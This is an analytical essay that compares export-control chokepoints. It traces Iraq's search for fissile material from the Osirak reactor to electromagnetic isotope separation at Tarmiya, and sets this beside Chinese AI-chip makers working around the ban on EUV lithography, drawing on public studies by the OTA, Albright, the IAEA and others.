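# Alternative routes around a technology chokepoint: Iraq's calutrons and AI chips made without EUV

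## The two chokepoints and what a route around them must deliver

Export controls let a government refuse to license the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad. When they are meant to keep another state from making something, they usually target one difficult step in its manufacture. That step is a chokepoint if few suppliers can perform it, so that denying it should stop or slow everyone else. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, applied the word to the plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons. Governments now also look for chokepoints in the making of chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In both fields, the question is whether a determined state that is denied the hard step can reach the same end by a worse method.

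Iraq spent most of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, recounts that an Iraqi evaluation in 1981 chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), in which a magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War. One advantage the Iraqis saw was that the main equipment was not on any international export control list. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

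Chinese chipmakers are in a comparable position today because they cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. They can work around this in four ways: using older lithography machines, joining or stacking chips in one package, building larger clusters of weaker chips, and using algorithms that need less computation. How closely any of these resembles Iraq's calutrons depends on exactly what each chokepoint blocks.

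### Fissile material

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. In practice, a weapons programme chooses between uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and anything between the natural level and 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU). Weapons programmes usually aim for about 90%. The plutonium route needs no enrichment. Neutrons in a nuclear reactor turn part of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239, which a chemical plant then separates from the spent fuel.

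Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1%. Most methods therefore achieve very little in one pass, so operators have to chain many passes together. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a plant that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers needs 3,500 to 4,000 stages to reach 90% uranium-235, and one that spins the gas in centrifuges needs 40 to 90. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, a kilogram enriched to 3% takes 3.4 units, a kilogram at 20% takes 38, and a kilogram at 90% takes 193. Per kilogram of uranium-235 contained, that is roughly 113, 190 and 214 units. Most of the work of reaching 90% is therefore done below 20%, while the material still counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU). This is why a state with its own enrichment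 plant can easily more than double its output of weapon-grade uranium by feeding the plant LEU.

Most of the money the United States spent on its first bombs went to producing the nuclear material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium, accounted for $1.58 billion of that. Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs, accounted for $74 million, or about 4%. The project was an extreme case because it ran several untried methods side by side in wartime, but half a century later the Office of Technology Assessment still judged that producing the material was likely to cost a state many times as much as designing and making the other parts of the weapon. The basic principles of bomb design had been public for decades, and a state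 could finish the non-nuclear work in advance, which outsiders would struggle to detect. For a terrorist group building an improvised nuclear device, the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) calls acquiring enough HEU the most difficult step.

The same congressional office had compared a proliferator's options in 1977, in *Comparison of Routes to Nuclear Material*. A state could buy or steal the material, divert it from civil nuclear power, or build its own dedicated plants. The office judged the last option "the least subject to control", and found that many countries could get sufficiently detailed plans and that the resources required were modest. By 1993 it was calling these dedicated plants the principal chokepoints. The two judgements are compatible, because outside pressure can affect a weapons programme most at the stage of making the material, yet a state with time, money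 and some engineers may still complete that stage.

A common measure for comparing routes is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world. It is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out: 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. The uranium figure counts only the isotope, so it equals about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%. On the figures above, a plant that starts from natural uranium must process a little over six tonnes of it and perform some 5,400 units of separative work to obtain one significant quantity at 90%. According to Albright, Iraq's goal for each of its EMIS production units was 15 kg a year of 93% enriched uranium. This contains 14 kg of uranium-235, so a unit that met its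 goal would have needed about 21 months to produce one significant quantity.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common reading of the significant quantity as the least material a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's figure also affects its inspection budget, because inspectors must visit often enough that nobody can remove a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections. These objections matter little when comparing routes, since the same measure applies to all of them, but they matter a good deal when estimating the date by which a state could have a weapon.

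Once the material exists, the remaining time can be short. The IAEA estimates that turning HEU or plutonium metal into finished weapon components takes seven to ten days, while starting from uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 takes three to twelve months. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants are already built and working, and that the rest of the device is ready.

### How an AI chip is made

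Each AI chip sold by Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, distinguishes two main components, the logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, often called a chiplet if it is designed to be joined with others. The logic die does the arithmetic. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. An interposer lies underneath and wires the two together.

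The logic die begins as part of a silicon wafer, on which a factory builds up billions of transistors and their connections layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can produce finer patterns. Kwang and Lee describe two kinds of machine in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light at wavelengths such as 193 nanometres, and the better ones put a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the focus. EUV machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. A DUV machine can approach the finer patterns through multi-patterning, in which the factory builds one layer out of several coarser printing steps, but each added step can introduce misalignment or defects. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines and also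 makes DUV machines.

Finer patterns fit more transistors into each square millimetre, so each die can do more arithmetic. Manufacturers group their production methods into process nodes named in nanometres, though the names no longer match the size of any one feature. According to Epoch AI, the frontier AI chips of 2025 were made on nodes of the 3 to 5 nm class. One of these nodes, Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's N3P, fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre.

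A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more arithmetic than fits on one die have to place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The package of such a chip is as important as the silicon, because the memory must deliver data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. That takes thousands of tiny, closely packed connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can offer. An interposer, usually a plain silicon die with dense copper wiring, provides them. This kind of assembly is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

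EUV is therefore used at the start of the chain and CoWoS at the end, while HBM comes from separate factories in between. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers of that memory. The tightest link changes over time, even for companies that are allowed to buy everything. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that CoWoS capacity once limited the industry, and that the shortage has since moved to the factories for advanced logic and memory.

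In 2019 the United States put Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that barred it from American technology and equipment. Kwang and Lee report that Washington extended its restrictions to the whole Chinese semiconductor industry three years later. Export restrictions keep EUV machines out of China altogether. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's remaining foreign HBM to smuggling and to a stockpile of Samsung memory from the end of 2024. CoWoS is a TSMC service, so a designer that TSMC may not serve can get neither dies nor CoWoS packaging from it.

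Epoch AI describes three standard ways to raise a chip's computing power: denser transistors, a larger die, and more dies in one package. The gains multiply. A company without EUV is mostly blocked from the first but can push harder on the other two. It can also connect more chips together or reduce the computation they have to do.

### Four questions for every route

The Office of Technology Assessment faced a similar problem of comparison in 1993, with about ten methods of enriching uranium to rank by the worry they ought to cause. It scored each on whether a state could obtain the know-how and components, on how hard the plant was to run, and on how easily outsiders would detect it. In the overall rating availability and operation counted double. With some adjustment the same approach works for chips, and it comes down to four questions:

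1. How much does the route deliver in a year?
2. At what cost?
3. Which controlled inputs does it still need?
4. How visible is it?

For fissile material, the answer to the first question is a number of significant quantities. For chips, the nearest counterpart is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A route's output in H100e is its chip's rated processing power divided by that of the H100, multiplied by the number of chips produced. Epoch AI warns that this measure leaves out memory, software and the speed of the links between chips, which can matter a lot in actual use. A programme with too little fissile material for a bomb gets no meaningful nuclear explosion, whereas half as much computing power is still useful. Better algorithms add no chips, so their yield has to be measured as computation saved.

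A route around a chokepoint can use up electricity, skilled staff and years as well as money, and in chipmaking it can also lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips or packages that work. Secrecy is also expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full-scale clandestine weapons programme without foreign help could cost 10 to 50 times as much as an open or assisted effort to build one or two bombs. A government may still accept a method that would ruin a private firm. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can keep funding its chip industry without worrying about returns on the investment.

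The question about inputs shows whether a route still depends on the same suppliers. A factory without EUV may still need imported DUV machines, and a package of older dies may still need foreign memory. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) observes that steps relying on widely available know-how and equipment are poor candidates for control. A route made up only of such steps is the hardest to stop. If a route needs even one scarce part, exporting governments can apply pressure there too, provided they know about it.

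Outsiders may recognise an enrichment plant by its size or power consumption, or because no civil purpose would justify building it. They have their best chance of discovering a secret weapons programme when it is producing fissile material. Chip factories and data centres have an obvious commercial purpose, so their existence alone proves little. Analysts can learn more from the finished chips. When they took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

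## 1945–1981: plutonium as the route that avoids enrichment

Plutonium is attractive to a state that cannot enrich uranium because the two are different elements, so a chemical plant can separate them. Uranium's isotopes are hard to separate chemically.

A state that takes the plutonium route needs a reactor, fuel for it, and a reprocessing plant instead of an enrichment plant. At the reprocessing plant, operators chemically separate the plutonium from used fuel, working behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. How far this route avoids enrichment depends on the reactor. Some reactors run on natural uranium, but they need graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). Reactors that use ordinary water need enriched fuel, so a state that buys one still depends on someone else's enrichment plant.

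The United States showed in 1945 that the plutonium route worked. The bomb it tested in New Mexico that July and the one it dropped on Nagasaki in August both contained plutonium from the Hanford reactors, while the Hiroshima bomb contained enriched uranium.

### India and North Korea

India followed with a test in May 1974. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, the United States had provided the reactor's heavy water, and Indian engineers had built the reprocessing plant that separated the plutonium from the spent fuel. The suppliers had asked for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and India described the test as a peaceful explosion. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 the main exporting countries began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common guidelines. They agreed to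 sell listed nuclear goods only if the IAEA could inspect their use, and to show restraint in selling reprocessing and enrichment plants.

Such rules could do much less about North Korea, which built its own reactor at Yongbyon and started it in 1986. The reactor used graphite and natural uranium, so the country could make the fuel itself, and the control system had to rely on inspection and bargaining. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that their measurements did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions.

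### Iraq buys a reactor

Iraq had neither India's early start nor North Korea's ability to build a reactor alone. It had also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which obliged it to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Albright reports that Iraq first tried to buy a natural-uranium reactor from Canada and France but failed, partly because exporters had tightened their controls after the Indian test. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that the gas-cooled graphite reactor Iraq wanted from France could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France offered a research reactor instead, and Iraq bought it in 1976. The French called it Osirak and the Iraqis called it Tammuz-1. Accounts of its power differ because the French design was rated at 70 megawatts,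 while the Iraqi version, according to Reiter, could have run only at 40.

Osirak used ordinary water, which made it a relatively poor producer of plutonium. It also needed fuel enriched to 93%, which could itself be used in a bomb. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a substitute fuel called Caramel, eventually enriched to only 7%, and France tried to change the terms of the sale, but Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet commercially available, so France kept to the original contract and shipped about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 1980. The shipment contained about 11 kg of uranium-235, a little under half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

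Iraq continued to deny that it had meant to make plutonium outside safeguards. But in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, had publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. This claim rests on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear official whom several colleagues and former inspectors have accused of exaggeration.

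### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

Albright gives three estimates of the reactor's yearly plutonium output. Iraq later declared that in the second half of 1979 its scientists had put the maximum at 2 kg. Unofficial French estimates were reportedly about twice Iraq's figure, and Israeli estimates about four times it. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the reactor could produce about 1 kg a year if Iraq exposed a modest amount of extra uranium to its neutrons, and possibly as much as 10 kg if Iraq exposed a great deal. At these rates, the reactor would take anywhere from less than a year to eight years to produce 8 kg of plutonium, the IAEA's benchmark.

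| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, modest scheme | about 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | at most 2 kg | 4 years |
| French, unofficial | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, large scheme | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |

Some estimates fell well outside this range. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. At the other extreme, JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three A-Bombs* reported that Senator Alan Cranston told a Senate hearing after the raid that internal IAEA documents put the reactor's potential at up to three bombs a year.

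Reactor physics explains only part of this spread. A high output required much more uranium and many more operations around the core, which would have made the work easier to notice. The CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could carry out the 10 kg scheme without the French or the IAEA detecting it, and noted that the scheme would have used perhaps six loads of French fuel where three or four were normal. The high figures are therefore estimates of what the reactor could produce if nobody was watching or if Iraq no longer cared about being detected.

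### Whether inspection would have worked

Roger Richter, a former American inspector for the IAEA, thought Iraq could have deceived the agency. Inspectors would have come every two weeks at most, and Iraq had already kept them out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site. France replied that its own staff would always be there. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reported that the French government had disclosed a secret agreement to keep French personnel at the reactor until 1989. Michel Pecqueur, head of the French atomic energy commission, said their presence made it "impossible" for Iraq to stockpile bomb material, and that France would have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had tried.

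The agency's own defence was weaker. In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, written for the IAEA in 1981, Gruemm said that the agency had not yet detected a diversion or had a false alarm. That record did not rule out undetected diversions, and Iraq later managed a very small one. In the late 1980s it secretly irradiated Iraqi-made fuel in its safeguarded, Soviet-supplied research reactor and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it. Another 2.26 grams from a fuel element exempt from safeguards brought Iraq's total to about five grams, or 1/1,600 of a significant quantity.

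Hiding the production of kilograms would have been harder. Reiter estimates that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kg, in a building where foreign technicians worked every day. He also stresses that France could have stopped the reactor by not sending more fuel. French intentions therefore mattered, and *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports on leaked documents that describe secret French plans to keep Iraq from obtaining a weapon.

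Inspection and the threat of a fuel cut-off would probably have prevented Iraq from slowly and secretly accumulating plutonium at Osirak. They offered much less protection if the government decided to stop hiding and accept the consequences. In August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait had already brought sanctions, Iraq's leadership ordered the diversion of its IAEA-safeguarded HEU fuel, including the French fuel.

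### The raid and the secret replacement

Israeli agents damaged the core of Iraq's Osirak reactor with explosives in April 1979, while it was still in France, at La Seyne-sur-Mer near Toulon. On 7 June 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start, eight Israeli F-16s bombed it. The attack lasted less than two minutes and destroyed the reactor building and the control room, although the CIA found that many underground components had little or no damage. The Security Council condemned the attack in Resolution 487. According to the London Review of Books (1991), the resolution called the bombing of a safeguarded reactor a serious threat to the whole IAEA inspection regime.

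Iraq first tried to replace the reactor it had lost. France agreed in principle to help rebuild it, then let the talks fail. Iraq also asked companies in several countries about putting a reactor underground. Russia studied the idea and projected huge costs, and a foreign firm advised that intelligence agencies would probably detect the site anyway.

The remaining option was for Iraq to build its own reactor. In the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), Iraqi officials date this secret effort, Project 182, to 1984 or 1985, after the French talks had broken down. Hamza said that it began in the late 1970s. The planned 40-megawatt reactor would have used natural uranium and heavy water. Its design was based on the NRX, a Canadian reactor that had also been the basis for India's. Albright estimates that such a reactor could have made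 8 to 10 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, at least one significant quantity. It would have run on Iraqi uranium with no French staff on site, so neither of the checks on Osirak would have applied.

Project 182 never got past the design stage. The reactor needed 30 to 40 tonnes of heavy water, but Iraq had only read the technical literature on making it and taken some preliminary laboratory measurements. Iraq also planned to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the ruins of Osirak. By 1988 the designers could see that the project would take large domestic and foreign resources, and the electromagnetic separation programme had priority for Iraq's engineers and workshops. The leadership let the project lapse midway through that year. Some plutonium work, on heavy water and on uranium metal for fuel, continued until the war, but by then enrichment looked more promising.

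Iraq therefore turned to enrichment after failing on the plutonium route, which was supposed to avoid it. It could not build a reactor alone, so the hard step was finding a seller, and after 1981 it could not find one. *Nuclear*, by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, also concludes that losing Osirak and failing to replace it compelled Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment programme.

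### Did the bombing delay Iraq?

The best-known testimony comes from Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who headed the enrichment programme. He told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst and that the programme could not have been implemented without it. Iraqi officials had an interest in tracing the programme to an Israeli attack, so his word alone is weak evidence. The sequence of events partly supports him. Iraqi scientists had been assessing enrichment methods before the attack in June 1981, but the leadership decided to pursue enrichment only afterwards, and chose electromagnetic separation later that year. Jaffar had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, and Saddam brought him back in September 1981.

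Reiter argues that the raid failed. In his view, Osirak was a poor source of plutonium and inspectors would probably have caught any serious attempt to use it, so Israel destroyed very little bomb-making capacity. He argues that the raid instead led to a programme hidden from the IAEA, which grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as cover. Jaffar reportedly advised Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

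The raid explains Iraq's turn to secrecy and enrichment better than it explains the eventual size of the effort. The Iraq Survey Group found that the enrichment office set up in January 1982 employed no more than several hundred people, and that Iraq took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only towards the end of its war with Iran, which lasted until 1988. Much of the growth therefore came six years or more after the raid, and the war is at least as plausible a motive for it.

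Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's argument the best case that the raid succeeded. Tamsett pointed out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argued that the raid had forced Iraq off the plutonium route and into enrichment, where it met problems of supply, science and engineering that it could not overcome. Without the raid, the same money and people might have gone into secret plutonium reactors. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumed Osirak would produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq would hardly have started a secret reactor while it still had Osirak. He adds that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too. If so, the absence of a bomb in 1991 is poor evidence that the raid succeeded.

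In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer drew on newer Iraqi sources and accepted part of each case. She concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Her account fits the record better than either of the simpler ones, but it depends on a judgement about Iraqi intentions before 1981, which Saddam's own statements make hard to settle. The raid may have persuaded him to seek a bomb, unless he had already decided to, in which case it changed Iraq's method.

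The raid also left foreign analysts focused on reactors when Iraq had turned to enrichment. In June 1983 the CIA reported that it had identified no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It thought that Iraq could not produce bomb material before the 1990s without much more foreign help, and that even then production would depend on a foreign supplier providing a sizeable reactor fairly soon. The only routes it gave any chance of success by the early 1990s used reactors to produce plutonium. By the time of the report, Jaffar's enrichment office had been at work for more than a year.

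## 1981–1990: Iraq builds electromagnetic separation

When Jaffar's enrichment office opened in January 1982, its chosen method, electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), was about forty years old, and other countries that enriched uranium used better methods. Iraq chose EMIS largely because it could hope to build the machines itself.

### How the method works

An EMIS machine, or separator, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and accelerates them into a beam, which a magnetic field bends. Uranium-238 atoms are slightly heavier than uranium-235 atoms, so they follow a slightly wider curve and land in a separate collector a short distance away. Operators then stop the machine, recover the uranium and put the enriched part through a second machine to enrich it further.

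One pass through an electromagnetic separator enriches uranium far more than one pass through a porous barrier or a centrifuge, so two stages can be enough to reach weapon grade, whereas a diffusion plant needs thousands. But each machine processes very little uranium. The charged atoms in the beam repel one another, so a stronger beam tends to spread until the two isotopes overlap. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, identify this spreading as an important limit on the machine's efficiency. Both men had served on the inspection teams in Iraq, Davis as an expert on particle accelerators and Kay as a team leader. A state that wants a lot of enriched uranium from this method needs many machines, and people to clean, repair and restart them after every batch.

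Physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the American version, the calutron. The Manhattan Project at first expected calutrons to be the main source of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for its bombs, but engineers ran into serious problems when they scaled the machines up at Oak Ridge. The project ended up using calutrons for the final stage of enrichment, after other methods had enriched the uranium part of the way. They produced the HEU in the Hiroshima bomb. After the war the method fell out of use because it was uneconomic, and the United States declassified much of the technology.

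### Why Iraq chose it

In its 1981 evaluation, Iraq ranked EMIS first and gaseous diffusion second, and rejected gas centrifuges as too difficult for it at the time. Several of the reasons Albright lists for choosing EMIS concern access. Export control lists covered neither the main equipment nor the software, scientists could read about EMIS in the open literature, and Iraqi workshops could design and make the main equipment for the prototypes. Davis and Kay agree that the lists had this gap, and write that any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics that EMIS required.

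Iraq also chose EMIS because the machines suited engineers who had little experience of making such equipment. An EMIS machine is large and stands still, whereas a centrifuge spins at very high speed and takes great precision to make. The separators also work independently, so one that breaks down stops only its own production. In a diffusion or centrifuge plant, gas flows from one stage to the next, so one failure can disturb many other stages.

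Iraq also had some local advantages. Its scientists had worked on subjects related to EMIS in the 1970s and already knew something about magnets and vacuum technology. Davis and Kay point to the country's cheap electricity, including a large hydroelectric capacity that was idle much of the time. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq bought large quantities of uranium between 1979 and 1982 and reported only some of it to the IAEA. Iraq could therefore tolerate a method that used a lot of electricity and wasted uranium more easily than many other countries could.

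The Iraqi evaluators also recognised that the process was expensive, needed many workers and used uranium inefficiently. It would take a long period of research and development to produce any significant amount of enriched uranium. These would have been good reasons for a company selling reactor fuel to choose another method, but Iraq cared more about avoiding foreign suppliers. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of inspection findings by the Federation of American Scientists, traces this preference to a debate after the bombing of Osirak, when Iraq decided to make its nuclear programme more self-sufficient.

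Jaffar later gave inspectors a more innocent explanation, saying that the government had moved from reactors to enrichment because the investment would leave Iraq with trained people and factories useful for other purposes. He also claimed at first that the enriched uranium was for research reactors and a future nuclear power industry. The first claim may be partly true, but electromagnetic enrichment makes little sense for power reactors. According to FAS, enriching a gram of uranium to the 3.5% used in a power reactor would take five times as much energy by this method as the reactor could get from it.

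### Tarmiya and its twin

Progress was slow. Iraqi scientists did the basic research at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre where Osirak had stood, from 1982 to 1987. They first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986, four years after the office opened. A set of larger experimental machines began enriching uranium at Tuwaitha in the spring of 1988.

Iraq ordered a factory before it had these machines. In April 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to put up a few dozen buildings to Iraqi specifications at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for about $110 million. It set aside another $55 million for the power supply and the buildings where chemists would recover the enriched uranium. The plant was to reach its goal of 15 kg a year with 90 separators, 70 for the first stage of enrichment and 20 for the second.

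Late in 1987 Iraq decided to build an expensive copy of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, further north. This time an Iraqi contractor did the work, reusing the Tarmiya plans with small changes. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the copy was meant to replace Tarmiya if that plant went out of action, or to add to its production. Albright stresses the first purpose, which was an obvious precaution after 1981. If an enemy found and destroyed one site, the other might survive, and Ash Sharqat was more likely to stay secret because no foreigners had built it.

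Iraq first intended to start both plants at about the same time. By early 1990 it had decided to fill Tarmiya with separators before installing any at Ash Sharqat, because Ash Sharqat was a remote northern site with too little housing and Iraq could not train staff for two plants at once. Tarmiya was already short of trained people. Electromagnetic separation spared Iraq from importing a finished enrichment plant, but Iraq still had to create a small industry of workshops and factories to make the equipment and prepare the uranium for both plants.

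The table compares Iraq's plans with what existed when the Gulf War bombing began in January 1991. The dates for the first-stage separators come from a schedule that Iraq drew up in late 1988 or early 1989.

| | Plan | January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage separators at Tarmiya | 24 by December 1990, 70 by February 1993 | 8 |
| Second-stage separators at Tarmiya | 20 | none |
| Ash Sharqat | a copy of Tarmiya | buildings 80–90% complete, no separators |
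| Weapon-grade uranium | 15 kg a year from each plant | none |

Iraq had started work on the next 17 first-stage separators in July 1990 but had not finished installing any of them. Without the second stage, the plant could not have produced weapon-grade uranium as designed, even if the first eight machines had worked perfectly.

The eight separators worked badly. In their best month, November 1990, they produced a total of about 150 grams of uranium, averaging 4% uranium-235. Albright calculates that this was about 5% of their design output. Some components were unreliable and others were poorly made. Running the separators independently did not help much, because they all shared the same weaknesses. Albright argues that until Iraq fixed these, output would have stayed low no matter how many more machines it installed. Iraqi staff later admitted that the first group of separators had become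 a research project rather than the start of production, as planned.

Davis and Kay were more impressed. They found equipment built to the highest standards and good engineers who had dealt with the relevant problems in their prototypes. Iraq had also added computer controls, which the Americans lacked in the 1940s, partly in the hope of needing fewer workers. Albright himself considers the magnets more advanced than the wartime ones, and for that reason declines to call the Iraqi machines calutrons. (The Iraqis called them "Baghdadtrons".) He also studied the monthly production reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad, which are better evidence of the machines' performance than their design or their builders' confidence. Despite some improvements on the American machines, Iraq ran into trouble at the same point as Oak Ridge, when it tried to go from a few machines to many.

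### The shortcut through low-enriched uranium

Iraq could have obtained much more enriched uranium from the same plants by feeding them low-enriched uranium (LEU). A separator can process only a limited number of atoms in a given time. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, so nearly all of the separator's capacity goes into moving uranium-238. In uranium enriched to 2.5%, 25 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, so the same beam carries about three and a half times as much of it.

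On that ratio alone, a plant designed for 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would produce a little over 50 kg, because someone else had already done part of the enrichment. Iraqi estimates for each plant with 2.5% feed ranged from roughly 40 to 50 kg. That amount would have contained 37 to 47 kg of uranium-235, or one and a half to two of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The higher estimates assumed that everything worked. An Iraqi study of September 1987 projected only about 27 kg a year from Tarmiya with LEU feed, unless engineers could improve the second-stage separators. LEU would have reduced the load on the first stage, but the second stage would then have limited output.

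The same study shows how heavily Iraq's timetable depended on LEU. Tarmiya would produce its first 15 kg by about January 1993 with natural uranium, but could do so by August 1991 with a stock of 1.7 tonnes of LEU. In 1988, Iraq had adopted a plan to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991, and only the schedule with LEU came close to meeting that date.

The study did not name a source for the LEU. Iraq owned 1.77 tonnes of very similar material, bought from Italy, but it was under IAEA safeguards. The study's author told inspectors that he had been given the figures and did not know about the Italian uranium. Albright thinks the study strongly implies a plan to divert that uranium. Iraq never diverted it, and in the late 1980s looked abroad for LEU not under safeguards. It hoped to get some from Brazil, part of whose nuclear programme was outside IAEA inspection. Iraq declared that the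 search had failed, Brazil denied supplying anything, and inspectors found no evidence to the contrary.

The method's most attractive feature was that Iraq could build separators without buying equipment that other governments controlled. But to run them at their most productive, Iraq needed a material that those governments did control. Without it, Iraq could still use the method, but more slowly.

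### The other enrichment methods

Iraq expected gaseous diffusion, its second choice in 1981, to provide the LEU it could not buy. Hamza, who headed the diffusion programme's theoretical group in the early 1980s, remembered a more ambitious order to make HEU directly, and to aim for LEU only if EMIS succeeded. The diffusion group developed one type of porous barrier that separated isotopes measurably, but it failed to copy the compressors that push the gas through. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had also feared that obtaining the necessary supplies would attract attention. By 1987 or 1988 the leadership could see that the work was going badly, and Iraq ended it in 1989.

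Chemical enrichment, which exploits very small differences in how the two isotopes react, then became Iraq's main hope for producing LEU. The IAEA reported in 1996 that Iraq pursued it to feed the separators with LEU instead of natural uranium. By 1990 Iraq hoped to build a plant producing about five tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4 to 8%. The most promising version of the process was still a concept late that year, but Iraq had begun to gather components for a smaller pilot plant that would use a simpler version.

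Iraqi physicists also tried to separate the isotopes with lasers from 1981. FAS reports that export controls and refusals by several suppliers severely hampered this work by keeping critical equipment out of Iraq. The effort was also loosely organised and never separated any uranium. In 1987 Iraq reduced it to monitoring developments elsewhere and moved some of its best people to EMIS. Export controls had therefore helped to block a more modern method than EMIS, though they did nothing to stop EMIS itself.

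The centrifuge programme grew out of the diffusion group, which broke away from Jaffar's organisation in August 1987 and moved to its own site on the edge of Baghdad under Mahdi al-Ubeidy. Inspectors mostly attributed the split to a clash of personalities and to the group's belief that EMIS was moving too slowly. According to Hamza, Ubeidy had boasted that he could enrich uranium by diffusion, failed when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, challenged him to do it, and blamed Jaffar for giving him too little support. Kamel took charge of the group, which turned to centrifuges.

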